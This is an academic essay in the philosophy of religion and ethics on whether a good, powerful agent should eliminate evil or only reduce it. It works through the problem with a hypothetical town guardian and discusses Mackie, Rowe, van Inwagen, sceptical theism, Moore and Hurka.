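# Whether a well-intentioned agent should aim to eliminate evil or only reduce it

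## What the question asks

Most people expect a good agent to oppose evil, but it is less clear whether an agent with enough power should eliminate it or only reduce it. The question belongs to ethics, but much of the writing on it comes from philosophers of religion, who have asked for centuries why a good and all-powerful God would leave any evil in the world, and from political philosophers, who ask how far a state may go in making its citizens behave well.

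Suppose a town has a well-meaning guardian that wants to get rid of wrongdoing and can control how much of it occurs. It can stop none of the wrongs, some, most, or all of them, including every lie. How much wrongdoing should it allow? None seems the natural answer, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie, arguing against the existence of God, assumed that a good being always eliminates evil as far as it can. But the townspeople might lose something if they never again had a temptation to resist, and the guardian might be able to eliminate all wrongdoing only by doing something terrible. The townspeople might also reasonably question its authority to make this choice.

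### The broad and narrow senses of "evil"

Much depends on which evils the guardian would remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) defines evil in the broad sense as any bad state of affairs, wrongful action or character flaw, so a toothache and a harmless lie are both evils. Evil in this sense is either natural or moral. Natural evil is suffering that no one's wrongdoing causes, such as disease or hurricane damage. Moral evil is wrongdoing and bad character, together with the harm they cause, whether through intent or negligence. The guardian controls only moral evil, so people in the town would still get cancer even if it chose zero.

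The border between natural and moral evil shifts with what agents can prevent. Xunzi, a Confucian thinker of the third century BCE, held that flood and drought cannot cause famine under good government. *Evil* (Leezenberg, 2019) points out that this view blames calamities on bad human action and not on Heaven. Similarly, the American philosopher Claudia Card held that earthquakes, fires and floods are not evils if no moral agent causes or could prevent them. A review of her 2002 book, *The Atrocity Paradigm*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this tacitly assumes atheism, because an omnipotent God could prevent all of them. Likewise, if the guardian has power over the river as well as the townspeople and lets a flood through out of laziness, the flood is no longer a purely natural evil, because the guardian's negligence is among its causes.

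In the narrow sense, evil includes only the gravest wrongs, such as murder and torture, and not toothaches or white lies. People usually use the word this way today in moral, political and legal argument, and this sense applies only to moral agents and their actions. Philosophers disagree about which wrongs are grave enough to be evil. Two of their definitions are especially useful here because the guardian would count evils differently under each.

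Card started from atrocities, among them the Holocaust, the My Lai massacre and the genocide in Rwanda, and asked what they had in common. She defined an evil as a reasonably foreseeable, intolerable harm that culpable wrongdoing produces. A harm is intolerable if it takes away, or seriously risks taking away, the basics that make a life worth living from the standpoint of the person living it: food, clean water, social contact, freedom from severe suffering. The wrongdoer need not be malicious. Carelessness or indifference can be enough, and Card said in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001) news item that "the harm is what distinguishes ordinary wrongdoing from evil". In her later book, *Confronting Evils* (2010), she changed "culpable" to "inexcusable". According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means that the wrongdoer has no good excuse, and neither trivial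 reasons nor plain human weakness counts as one.

The philosopher Luke Russell first defines evil actions, as extreme wrongs for which the agent is to blame. Crofts (2022), in her review of his *Being Evil*, quotes his fuller definition, under which the wrong must either do extreme harm to at least one individual victim, with the agent fully culpable for that harm, or be appropriately connected to an actual or possible harm of that kind, with the agent fully culpable for the action.

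That last clause matters when an attempt fails. Suppose someone carries a bomb into a full room and the guardian stops him at the last moment. On the plain reading of Card's definition, no evil has occurred, because an evil is a harm and no one was harmed. On Russell's definition, the attempt is still an evil act. A guardian that stopped every such attempt would therefore have eliminated evil as Card defines it, but not as Russell does.

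The definitions can also differ on harms that many people share. Crofts objects that Russell's requirement of one extremely harmed victim excludes a company that does a little damage to a great many people for profit, for instance by polluting. Card included environmental poisoning in her list of atrocities, but as a threat to life on the planet rather than a minor local harm.

Philosophers also dispute whether evil is simply the far end of a scale of wrongness, as Russell thinks, or a different kind of thing. If Russell is right, a guardian that eliminates evil has removed only the wrongs above a threshold it picked, and the wrongs just below that threshold remain and are very nearly as bad. Those who think evil differs in kind look for a feature that distinguishes it from other wrongdoing. Todd Calder proposes that the evildoer, unlike many ordinary wrongdoers, intends significant harm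 to the victim. Hillel Steiner proposes that evil acts are wrong acts that give the doer pleasure. Steiner's view has the odd consequence that the guardian could eliminate evil acts by making all wrongdoing joyless, without preventing a single murder. His critics also object that a serial killer who takes no pleasure in killing still seems to be an evildoer.

For most purposes, the difference between the broad and narrow senses of evil matters more than any of these refinements. Shoplifting is wrong, but calling it evil would be hyperbole, as Russell remarks in The Conversation's *Does evil exist and, if so, are some people just plain evil?*. So a guardian that ends every murder but leaves petty theft has eliminated evil in the narrow sense and only reduced it in the broad sense. Someone who wants to eliminate evil, meaning atrocities, and someone who wants only to reduce it, meaning wrongdoing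 in general, may agree on everything the guardian should do. It is also much easier to argue for zero murders than for zero fibs, so anyone who argues that a town is better off with some wrongdoing needs to specify which wrongdoing.

The narrow sense also helps the guardian decide where to start. Card argued that political activists should put evils ahead of other injustices, for example by stopping domestic violence before securing equal pay. She meant that evils should get significant attention whatever else people do, not that lesser wrongs must wait until the greater ones are gone. Beit-Arie (2024), in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?*, likewise holds that evils call for more immediate and profound action than other wrongs. This advice sets an order but leaves open whether the guardian, after dealing with the murders, should carry on until it has dealt with the lies.

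Some writers, including the philosopher Phillip Cole and the historian Inga Clendinnen, would drop the word "evil" because they think it explains nothing. Even if they are right, the guardian's problem remains, since we can easily restate it with "the gravest wrongs" in place of "evil".

### Acts, dispositions and persons

"Eliminating evil" can mean getting rid of evil acts, of people's dispositions to commit them, or of evil persons. These are three different projects.

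Russell holds that a person can do something evil without being an evil person, just as a person can do an honest thing without being an honest person. In his view, an evil person is someone strongly disposed to do evil when free to act as they wish, without deception, threats or pressure. He includes the condition about freedom because of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a researcher told ordinary participants to give another person what appeared to be dangerous electric shocks, and many did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the results to suggest that most people are disposed to do evil when an authority presses them. If such a disposition were enough to make someone an evil person, most people would be evil.

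Now suppose that the guardian works by jamming every weapon and bolting every door at the right moment. It could bring evil acts to zero without changing the townspeople. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which an evil person spends years alone on a desert island, too busy surviving to feel any cruelty, but would become cruel again as soon as a victim appeared. The townspeople are likewise still disposed to evil, so the guardian can never stop intervening if evil acts are to stay at zero.

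The agent could instead change people's dispositions so that nobody wanted to do anything terrible. (The God Machine, an imaginary device that changes a person's mind just before a grave wrong, falls between the two methods.) Milgram's experiments suggest that this would be a very large undertaking, because it would mean changing nearly everyone, not just a few villains. Immanuel Kant thought no one could complete it, because he held that the propensity to put self-interest above the moral law is rooted in human nature and cannot be removed.

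Getting rid of evil persons sounds like a smaller job than ending evil acts, and it would not end them, because comparatively ordinary people also commit many extreme wrongs, especially in war. The phrase is also dangerously ambiguous, since the guardian might rid the town of evil persons by reforming, banishing or killing them. Russell thinks that calling someone an evil person implies that reform is hopeless. If he is right, only banishment and killing are left. Calder disagrees. He imagines a man who is disposed to do evil only because he is capricious and unprincipled, and whose disposition might change next year. It is hard to see why this man is any less evil than someone whose cruelty is fixed for life. A guardian that wrongly believed evil persons to be beyond reform would banish or kill people it could have changed.

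### Reducing an evil and tolerating it

Eliminating a specified kind of evil means bringing it to zero and keeping it there, while reducing it means lowering its amount or severity so that less remains. An agent who only reduces an evil does not necessarily tolerate the rest.

A guardian might cut a town's thefts from a hundred a year to ten and leave the rest for any of three reasons. It may have been unable to find the thieves, it may have got bored, or it may have refused to search every home every night because it thinks people are entitled not to have their homes searched. Ten thefts remain in each case, but only the guardian that refuses to search homes tolerates them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets three conditions for toleration: the agent judges the thing negatively, has the power to stop it, and deliberately refrains. Cohen (2013), in *Toleration*, adds that the reason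 for refraining must be principled, which excludes laziness and fear. Philosophers disagree somewhat about the power condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a powerless minority can still be tolerant if it would not suppress others even given the chance. This disagreement doesn't affect the guardian that refuses to search homes, because it has the power to stop the thefts.

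The puzzle of toleration is how it can be right, perhaps even obligatory, to put up with something wrong, such as theft. The usual answer is that the reasons for putting up with something are of a higher order than the reasons for objecting to it. They outweigh the objection in the circumstances without cancelling it, up to a limit beyond which the thing becomes intolerable. Anyone who wants the guardian to deliberately leave some evil in place needs reasons of this sort and has to say where the limit lies.

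The limit may leave no room for evils in the narrow sense, since Card defines them by intolerable harm. But she allows for cases where every option is terrible, as when an army will either enslave its prisoners or kill them, and someone who settles for slavery then "tolerates" an evil. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion finds this strange because it means tolerating the intolerable. It also suggests that a person who chooses slavery to prevent killing has a good, if tragic, excuse, so the slavery would not count as an evil under Card's definition.

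Her 2002 definition counts culpably tolerating a harm, as well as inflicting it, as a way of being responsible for an evil. On this account, a guardian that could stop the town's murders without any sacrifice, but let some happen for no good reason, would share responsibility for those murders. The guardian therefore needs a justification for stopping short just as much as for intervening.

### Four questions in one

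"Should the guardian eliminate evil?" runs together four questions:

- Is a world without evil the best one, or would the town be better with a little wrongdoing in it than with none?
- Is zero a sensible thing to aim at, given what it costs to get there and the chance of failing?
- Which means may the guardian use?
- Who has the authority to decide what counts as wicked in this town, and to act on it?

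A person can believe that a world without evil would be best and still deny that a well-intentioned agent should aim for it. Suppose a town would be best with no theft at all. A few street lamps might prevent most thefts, but preventing the last one would take a watchman on every staircase, and those watchmen would otherwise be putting out fires. In that case, the town should not aim to eliminate theft.

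Suppose instead that we could easily prevent the last theft, but only by framing an innocent man and hanging him as a warning. Having no thefts is then both desirable and achievable, and the objection is to the means.

Suppose instead that the guardian only has a quiet word with each thief, but is an uninvited stranger or a thief itself. The residents might agree with everything it says and still tell it not to interfere.

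The answers can also differ in the other direction. Perhaps a town with some wrongdoing in it is better, because people there learn to stand up to it. That alone would not entitle the guardian to watch a particular mugging and do nothing, because the woman being mugged may have a claim to its help whatever the town learns.

How far the four questions stay separate depends partly on moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that only the value of an act's outcomes makes it right or wrong. A consequentialist guardian would compare the towns its options would produce, including the harms and losses along the way, and choose the best. It would not treat any means as forbidden in itself, and its lack of authority would matter only if it had effects, such as residents resenting the guardian and rebelling.

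Moral absolutism is the view that some moral requirements hold whatever the consequences. A guardian that held "never kill the innocent" to be absolute would refuse to hang an innocent man even if hanging him would prevent ten murders. But absolutism does not settle which requirements are absolute. A guardian that instead held "never let a murder happen if you can stop it" to be absolute might hang him.

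## Whether a good agent must remove every evil it can

Debates about God are where philosophers have most closely examined what a good agent must do about evil. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie (1955) claimed that three common religious beliefs cannot all be true: that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists. These beliefs do not contradict each other on their own, so he added the premises that there are no limits to what an omnipotent being can do and that "a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can". It follows that a good and omnipotent being would eliminate all evil.

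The premise about good things applies to parents, governments and the guardian as much as to God. If it is true, the guardian should eliminate wrongdoing whenever it can, which largely settles the question. But defenders of God had strong reasons to look for exceptions, and their critics to rule them out, so the premise has been tested more thoroughly than any other principle about good agents.

### The exceptions

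The easiest exception is ignorance. Suppose a pickpocket works the town's market for a week and nobody notices, including the guardian. The guardian could have stopped him, but its failure to do so doesn't show that it is less than good. Van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, accepts this exception for a being whose ignorance is not its own fault, so it doesn't excuse a guardian that missed the pickpocket because it never looked. The exception also doesn't help defenders of God, since God is supposed to know everything.

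Mackie's phrase "as far as it can" seems to cover inability already, but the principle has to be about the evils an agent can prevent together, not about each evil it could prevent if it ignored the others. Suppose two muggings begin at the same moment at opposite ends of the town, and the guardian can reach either but not both. The guardian can prevent each mugging taken alone, but one of them will happen however good the guardian is.

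The most important exception covers evils whose removal would do more harm than good. Alvin Plantinga imagined a climber with a painfully bruised knee, whose doctor could end the pain by amputating the leg. The doctor knows about the pain and can remove it, but is no worse a person for leaving it alone. Nelson Pike, writing in 1963, used the example of a parent who makes a child swallow bitter medicine. The parent knowingly causes discomfort but has what Pike called a "morally sufficient reason". Plantinga later said that an agent "properly eliminates" an evil if it removes the evil without also removing a good that outweighs it or bringing about a greater evil. On this view, a good agent eliminates every evil that it can properly eliminate.

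Pike's phrase covers more than Plantinga's definition. Van Inwagen describes a woman, Alice, whose mother is dying in great pain. Alice longs for her mother to die today and has access to drugs that would kill her, but she may think it wrong to poison her, even without believing that another week of pain will lead to some greater good. Her reason is a rule about what she may do. If the rule is sound, her reason is morally sufficient, but it fits Plantinga's definition only if we count the poisoning itself as a worse evil than the pain. Such rules raise their own problems, and most writers in the debate about God have set them aside and weighed only goods and evils.

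William Rowe did so in 1979, in the version of the argument that *Is Theism Compatible with Gratuitous Evil?* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder 1999) calls the most widely taught and discussed. His example was a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and takes days to die, with no apparent benefit to anyone. His principle allows a good being to let intense suffering happen only if it could not prevent the suffering without losing some greater good or permitting some evil equally bad or worse. The words "equally bad" are a small change from Plantinga. They mean that a guardian may leave one mugging alone if stopping it would only lead the mugger to attack someone else just as badly in the next street.

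With all the exceptions included, the principle is this:

A good agent prevents every evil that it knows or ought to know about and can prevent, unless doing so would mean losing a greater good or allowing an evil at least as bad.

This is much weaker than Mackie's premise, but it is still demanding. If the town has a hundred thefts a year, the guardian may not allow ten of them just because stopping ninety is respectable. The guardian needs an excuse for each of the ten. If there is no excuse for any of them, the guardian should stop all hundred.

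In *Excessive Gratuitous Evil*, Kraay sets out two conditions that most writers accept for a good to excuse an agent who allows suffering. The good must not be available in some other way with less suffering, and it must be valuable enough to justify the suffering. Kraay uses the example of parents who send their children to dentists and piano teachers. A parent who chose a dentist who used no anaesthetic over an equally good but gentler one next door would fail the first condition, even though healthy teeth are worth having.

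Kraay also discusses an example from Bruce Russell that complicates the principle. A boy with an injured ankle wants to go out with his friends, and his mother lets him, although resting the ankle would be better for him. His pain does nobody any good, but her permission does some good because it lets him make his own decision. Similarly, the guardian might have a reason to permit lying without having any reason to want lies. If it permitted lying and everyone told the truth anyway, the townspeople would have the good of deciding for themselves, and nobody would have lied. An argument for the guardian's restraint is therefore not always an argument that the town is better with some wrongdoing in it.

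### How the agent's power affects its excuses

The parent who gives a child bitter medicine has an excuse only because there is no other way to cure the child. An omnipotent parent could cure the child without medicine, or make the medicine taste sweet. Mackie therefore thought that anyone who says God needs evil as a means to good has implicitly denied God's omnipotence, because this makes God subject to causal laws. He was willing to accept, as most believers do, that omnipotence does not include the power to do what is logically impossible. So an omnipotent being can be excused for leaving an evil in place only if the evil serves a good that logically could not exist without it. Forgiveness is a plausible example, since it requires a wrong to forgive.

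Mackie doubted many supposed connections of this kind, including the claim that good cannot exist without evil as its opposite. If everything were red, he argued, we would not notice redness and would have no word for it, but everything would still be red. Likewise, God might have made everything good without our noticing. And if some contrast were necessary, a tiny amount of evil would be enough. On this argument, the guardian could leave the town one fib and eliminate every other evil.

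A finite agent has more excuses than an omnipotent one, because it has to work through causes that may themselves do harm. For example, the guardian may be able to arrest a thief only by breaking down a door and terrifying the thief's children. Limited power reduces the number of evils an agent must answer for, but it does not excuse all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* points out that one could bring much the same argument against a deity well short of omnipotence, so long as it knew about many evils and could have prevented them.

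Causal excuses can also stop applying. Once a chemist produces a tasteless version of the medicine, a parent who still buys the bitter one needs a new reason. The guardian's excuse about the thief's children holds only until the guardian learns to pick locks. So a good agent whose power is growing should expect to leave less evil in place over time. An agent with no causal limits could justify only those evils that are logically tied to a greater good.

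An excuse that works for God may not work for the guardian, even though God's excuses have to pass the stricter test, because the guardian may lack God's authority. Van Inwagen imagines Dorothy, who has angina and needs to stop smoking and lose weight. A drug would stop her pain but leave the disease, and without the pain she would have no motive to change. He suggests that a doctor who withheld the drug to motivate her might be insufferably paternalistic, being only her fellow adult and fellow citizen, while it is far from clear that God would do wrong by acting this way. The guardian seems more like the doctor. It could correctly judge that a great good depends on someone's pain and still have no right to make that person suffer for it.

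### Mackie's regress

Mackie gave more attention to the idea that the world is better with some evil in it than it could be with none. Pain and disease make possible sympathy, heroism and the gradual success of doctors and reformers. On some accounts they also make possible soul-making, the development of good character through hardship and temptation. If these goods outweigh the pain and logically require it, then even an omnipotent being has an excuse for allowing it.

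Mackie was willing to grant much of this. Some would object that sympathy is valuable only as a means to making people happier, so it is absurd to prolong misery for the sake of sympathy. Mackie thought a believer could plausibly deny that, and did not press it. But he noted that a God who reasons this way is "not in our sense benevolent or sympathetic". A benevolent person wants there to be less misery, while this God lets misery continue in order to increase sympathy. Similarly, a guardian that allowed burglaries so that neighbours could comfort one another would be encouraging the townspeople to want less suffering without wanting that itself.

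The objection he called fatal is about cruelty. The opposites of sympathy and heroism include cruelty, callousness and cowardice. If sympathy is a more important good than pleasure, then by analogy cruelty is a more important evil than pain, and a good God would want above all to eliminate it. Yet there is plenty of cruelty. The appeal to sympathy cannot explain this, because sympathy requires only that someone suffers, not that someone else enjoys making them suffer.

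To justify cruelty, then, the defender needs a further good that cruelty makes possible. Mackie considered "the increase of benevolence in proportion to cruelty", which does require some cruelty. But this good also has an opposite, the increase of cruelty in proportion to benevolence, and the defender must then explain why God permits that. Any further good the defender proposes will have its own opposite, so the same problem recurs without end.

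The regress shows that justifying pain does not by itself justify cruelty, but it does not prove that nothing could. A defender can stop the regress at any point by naming a good that requires the evils below it and outweighs all of them, as well as its own opposite. Mackie thought the most important candidate was free will, which has the advantage of attributing cruel acts to human beings rather than to God, but he rejected that defence too.

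This is a serious obstacle for the guardian, because much of the wrongdoing it has to decide about involves cruelty, such as malice, betrayal, or indifference to a victim. Disease is outside its control, so the town would still have occasions for comfort and courage even without wrongdoing. Someone who wants the guardian to leave some wrongdoing in place must name a good that requires wrongdoing in particular.

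### Whether there is a least amount of evil that will do

Suppose that the townspeople stay alert to injustice only if they meet some of it, and that this alertness is worth the harm the thefts do. Van Inwagen argues that there may be no minimum number of thefts that would keep them alert, so the guardian may be unable to follow the obvious rule of leaving only as many as are needed.

Van Inwagen rejects the principle that a good being prevents every evil that serves no outweighing good. He came to this view by considering a real crime. A man attacked a young woman in an isolated place, cut off her arms, raped her and left her to die, but she survived. Van Inwagen finds it fairly plausible that the world would be no worse if this had not happened, whereas most defenders of God would reply that some hidden good may depend on it.

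His main argument is about a prisoner called Blodgett, who is serving ten years for assault and asks an official to release him a day early. Van Inwagen assumes, for simplicity, that prison's only benefit is deterring crime. A sentence of ten years less a day deters people just as well as ten years, for all practical purposes, and a day in prison is an evil, so under the principle the official must agree. But Blodgett could have made the same request before his sentence began, and then asked for another day, and another. One day never makes a significant difference, so if he keeps asking he will never go to prison at all. Since that is absurd, van Inwagen concludes that the principle is false. A legislature has to set the sentence at some length, and it does nothing wrong by choosing an arbitrary one.

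He applies this to God with a story that he claims only is possible. In the story, human beings have separated themselves from God, and God wants them to see that they need rescuing. They will see this only if they live in a world with a great many horrors, but preventing any single horror would not change whether they see it. There is then no minimum number of horrors that would serve God's purpose, just as there is no minimum number of raindrops that could have fallen on nineteenth-century England and left it fertile. God has to stop preventing horrors at some point, and wherever that is, God could have spared another victim without defeating this purpose.

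He thinks governments are often in this position. A welfare state could always save one more family from misery by spending another $1,000, and could find the money without damaging the economy. But it cannot spend everything, so it picks a spending limit.

Almeida (2009), in *On Evil's Vague Necessity*, objects that the claims behind the argument contradict one another. Call the actual amount of evil *k*, and let *i* be some small fixed amount. Van Inwagen seems to need three claims:

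1. Any evil beyond *k* is unnecessary for God's purposes.
2. If any evil beyond a given amount is unnecessary, then any evil beyond that amount minus *i* is unnecessary too.
3. Some evil is necessary.

If we start at *k* and apply the second claim repeatedly, we find that evil beyond *k* − *i* is unnecessary, then evil beyond *k* − 2*i*, and so on down to zero. It follows that no evil is necessary, "not so much as the scratching of a finger", which contradicts the third claim.

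One way to avoid the contradiction is to make each reduction smaller than the last. Almeida supposes that God's purposes require some amount greater than 50 "turps", an invented unit of evil, and that each reduction removes half of what remains above 50. Starting from 60, the amount falls to 55, then to 52.5, and never reaches 50. There is then no least sufficient amount, and no contradiction. But this sets an exact boundary at 50, and van Inwagen had denied that there was any sharp cut-off. This version also would not help the guardian. Thefts come in whole numbers, so if the town needs more than 50 of them, the minimum is 51.

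Almeida suggests that there is a minimum but that it is vague, like the boundary between short and tall men, and he argues that this does not refute Rowe's principle. Kraay (2014), in *Peter van Inwagen on Gratuitous Evil*, adds that vagueness gives an agent no reason to choose a doubtful case. If God needed a hairy prophet, God would not make one who was borderline bald. Similarly, the guardian should leave a number of thefts that is definitely enough for its purpose. It still has to ask whether there is a smallest number that is definitely enough.

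A further problem with Blodgett is that if ten years in prison deters many assaults and no time in prison deters none, the days in between must make some difference, however hard to detect. If a ten-year sentence prevents ten assaults, each day prevents about 1/365 of an assault on average. Both that benefit and one day of a ten-year sentence are easy to overlook, but the official can weigh one against the other. The guardian can likewise estimate how much the next theft is likely to add to the town's alertness, and stop thefts once that benefit is less than the harm. It cannot find that point precisely, but the arbitrariness then comes from its poor information and is a reason to estimate carefully.

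Kraay's own criticism is that van Inwagen relies on satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough when a better one is available. Herbert Simon brought the idea into economics in the 1950s to describe people who cannot list and evaluate every possible outcome, a limitation God does not have. Some philosophers defend satisficing even for agents who know that they could do better. John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that improves every day forever. Its owner would always get a better wine by waiting another day, but would never drink it by waiting forever, so Pollock thought any sufficiently good day would do. Roy Sorensen replied that no choice of day is rationally permissible. Kraay thinks that van Inwagen cannot simply assume Pollock's side of this dispute. Even if satisficing is permissible, an agent that settles for good enough could be surpassed by one that does better, whereas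 God is supposed to be unsurpassable.

These objections are less damaging for the guardian, which nobody expects to be unsurpassable. It has limited time and information, and if forty thefts and forty-one would serve the town about equally well, it does no great wrong by stopping at forty-one. But van Inwagen's argument works only where some good requires a substantial amount of evil, which he has to assume from the start. Where no good does, zero is a definite place to stop. The argument also doesn't excuse leaving far too much evil. Kraay points out that accepting that God may permit some pointless evil doesn't mean accepting that God may permit any amount of it. Likewise, a guardian that left four thousand thefts where forty would do could not justify this by saying it had to draw the line somewhere.

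The victim of the forty-first theft may still be unimpressed. Van Inwagen admits that his account would give victims little comfort, but says that comfort is not its purpose, just as it is not the purpose of a medical board investigating a child's death during surgery. But his board clears the surgeon because the surgeon could not have anticipated what went wrong. The guardian foresaw the theft and could have stopped it without giving anything up, and it can tell the victim only that anyone else it left unprotected would have had the same complaint.

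### Goods that nobody can see

Most defenders of God, unlike van Inwagen, keep Rowe's principle but deny that we can tell when an evil serves no greater good, a position called sceptical theism. Alston replied to Rowe that human cognitive capacities are too limited to make that judgement. Michael Bergmann holds that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of are representative of all the goods and evils there are. If so, our failure to see any point in the fawn's death is weak evidence that it has none.

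Sceptical theism has an awkward consequence for anyone who might prevent an evil. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning in a river and can think of no good that would justify letting the child drown. If her failure to think of one is little evidence that none exists, it is unclear how she can know that she should jump in. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in 2003 that sceptical theism undermines ordinary moral reasoning in this way, and Stephen Maitzen has argued that it threatens our obligation to prevent terrible suffering.

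Bergmann and Michael Rea replied that believers have other grounds for helping, such as the belief that God has commanded it. They also held that people should act on the goods and evils they have reason to expect, without first ruling out everything they might have missed. The first reply doesn't help an agent that has received no command. The second seems more widely useful, because unknown goods might just as well depend on the rescue as on the drowning. If the woman has no idea which is more likely, she can reasonably act on her knowledge that a child is about to die. Critics can answer that having no idea is different from knowing that the possibilities cancel out. But that worry applies to every choice, including the choice not to rescue the child.

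By the same reasoning, the guardian cannot allow a murder just because some good beyond its understanding might come of it, since it could say that about every murder. An outweighing good excuses the guardian only if it has some reason to expect that good.

William Hasker raises a related worry about motivation. If people knew that God prevents every gratuitous evil (roughly, every evil whose prevention would make the world better overall), they could infer that any evil that does occur is for the best. They would then seem to have no reason to work to prevent a disease or to refrain from a crime. Hasker concludes that God must allow some gratuitous evil so that people continue to take morality seriously. God could hide the policy instead, but Hasker thinks this would take a "massive disinformation campaign" unworthy of God. His view sounds self-defeating, since evil that keeps people moral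 seems to serve a purpose. He replies that only the existence of some gratuitous evil serves that purpose, and that each particular instance remains gratuitous.

If a town had a guardian known to stop every pointless wrong, a man who saw a mugging go ahead could assume that the guardian had a reason for allowing it, and walk on. A thief could tell himself that the guardian would have jammed the lock if the theft were going to do any real harm.

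Kraay doubts that many people would reason like this. A good number of believers already think that God prevents all gratuitous evil, but they also think that stealing is wrong whatever its consequences, so their belief about God gives them no excuse to steal. Hasker replies that such people are relatively few and that a great many others do lose motivation, but Kraay notes that Hasker offers no evidence for either claim. Hasker would also have to show that the loss of motivation is worse than all the gratuitous evil that God could otherwise have prevented. For the town, that means comparing the harm done by some complacent residents with the harm done by every pointless theft, assault and murder that the guardian would have to allow to keep them from becoming complacent.

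## Whether compassion and courage can justify the evils they respond to

An outweighing good excuses an agent for allowing an evil only if the good is impossible without the evil. Compassion and courage look like promising candidates because their connection with evil seems logical and not just causal. A chemist may find a way to make bitter medicine tasteless, but no discovery could make it possible to pity someone for being perfectly well.

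The argument from these virtues runs as follows:

1. Compassion, courage and hatred of evil are good in themselves, not only because of what they lead to.
2. Each of them is a response to something bad, so none of them can exist unless something bad does.
3. A world without evil would therefore lack some great goods.

The argument holds that an hour of compassion is valuable even if it changes nobody's character and does the sufferer no good, so it differs from the claim that hardship causes people to develop good character. To show that the guardian should leave some evil in place, it also needs the premise that goods like compassion outweigh the evils they respond to.

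### Moore's mixed goods

In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore accepted the first premise but rejected the conclusion that any real evil is worth having. He thought compassion and courage each combine an awareness of something bad with hatred of it. To check that the badness matters, he imagined similar feelings about good things. There is nothing admirable about grimly enduring a beautiful view, or pitying a man because he is happy for good reason. Moore concluded that some admirable things would be lost "if there were no cognition of evil".

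But cognition is only awareness, and people can be aware of things that do not exist. An audience can pity King Lear, whose daughters shut him out in a storm, and hate Iago, who ruins Othello out of malice, even if the plays are pure invention. The second premise is therefore true only in the weaker sense that compassion requires the thought of suffering, whether or not anyone suffers. *Some Difficult Intuitions for the Principle of Universality* (2009), an article on intrinsic value, credits the philosopher Thad Metz with a similar point, that compassion at the thought of someone's pain seems good even where there is no pain.

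Moore used the term "mixed goods" for things that are good as wholes but have something evil or ugly as an essential part. He assessed their value using his principle of organic unities, which holds that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts are separately. Thomas Hurka, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, explains the principle with numbers in *Moore in the Middle* (2003). Suppose two things would each be worth 5 alone but are worth 15 together. On Moore's view, each part is still worth 5, and the other 5 belongs to the combination. He called this extra 5 the value of the whole "as a whole", and the full 15 its value "on the whole".

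Something can therefore be good as a whole and still bad on the whole. Moore's clearest example is the punishment of a wicked person. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10 and the pain of the punishment −6, but the fit between them is worth +11 as a whole, for a total of −5. (These numbers are invented, as are most of those below.) The combination is less bad than either evil alone, so the punishment would be worth inflicting, but it would have been better to have neither.

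Compassion works in a similar way. Suppose that a theatregoer's pity for an imaginary sufferer is worth 4. Moore thought that pity for a real sufferer is somewhat better, so let it be worth 5. If the real pain is worth −10, the total is 5 − 10 = −5. The situation as a whole is much worse than the theatregoer's, even though the pity is better.

Moore drew three conclusions:

- Where the evil is real, there is no reason to think that the evil together with the right response to it is ever good on the whole. He saw no reason to think that the ideal world would contain any actual evil at all.
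- Imaginary evil does belong in the ideal world, because without it there would be no tragedy, and no compassion or courage of the valuable kind.
- Where an evil already exists and nobody can avoid it, the right response makes things less bad, quite apart from any further effects.

The third conclusion does not justify evil, though it is easily mistaken for an argument that does. If a woman in the town is mugged and everyone shrugs, the total is −10. If a neighbour grieves with her, it is −5, so the neighbour's compassion is well worth having. But the guardian deciding whether to stop the mugging is choosing between −5, with both the mugging and the compassion, and 0, with neither.

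Fiction can replace real evils more easily as an occasion for compassion than for courage. Moore thought that imagined evils were enough for courage, but someone who pictures a battle is not brave in the way a soldier is. Still, courage requires danger, but not actual harm. A woman who runs into a burning house to find a child is brave even if she comes out unhurt and the child was in the garden all along. The guardian could create such occasions by staging fake kidnappings, but on Moore's view it would be better to provide fiction, because he held that a response based on a false belief in the evil is worth less than an ordinary response to fiction.

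Moore accepted that the appeal to organic unities is valid in principle, so some great good might logically include an evil. He said only that we have no reason to believe this of any actual case. His argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep an evil, but it does not prove that real evils always leave the total negative or explain why they would.

### Hurka's comparative principle

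Hurka offers a principle that would explain it. It builds on an account of virtue that he sets out in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010) and traces to several philosophers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Moore among them. We begin with some basic goods and evils, such as pleasure and pain, and then apply four rules:

- Loving something good for its own sake is good.
- Hating something evil for its own sake is good.
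- Loving something evil for its own sake is evil.
- Hating something good for its own sake is evil.

"Loving" here covers wanting a thing, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. "Hating" covers wanting it gone and being pained by its presence. The first two rules produce virtues, such as benevolence and compassion, and the last two produce vices, such as sadism and envy. The account is recursive, so the rules apply to their own results. Since compassion is good, admiring someone's compassion is a further good, and so is admiring the admirer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) points out that Moore stated all four rules but preferred to reserve the word "virtue" for traits that cause good and prevent evil.

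The rules do not settle how much a virtue is worth, so Hurka adds what he calls the comparative principle, that an attitude always has less value, positive or negative, than the thing it is directed at. In *Value Theory* he supports it with two examples. He thinks it cannot be better for there to be pain and compassion for it than for there to be neither, or for someone to have a vicious impulse and feel ashamed of it than to have neither the impulse nor the shame. The second example matters more for the guardian because the evil in it is moral.

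Suppose, following Hurka, that an attitude can be worth at most half as much as its object. Compassion for a pain of −10 is then worth at most +5, so the two together come to −5 at best, which is worse than the total of 0 without either. Virtue can therefore never outweigh its object, but it can still have significant value. If you give up 1 unit of your own pleasure to get someone else 10, your benevolence may be worth 5, so your own life goes better for the sacrifice.

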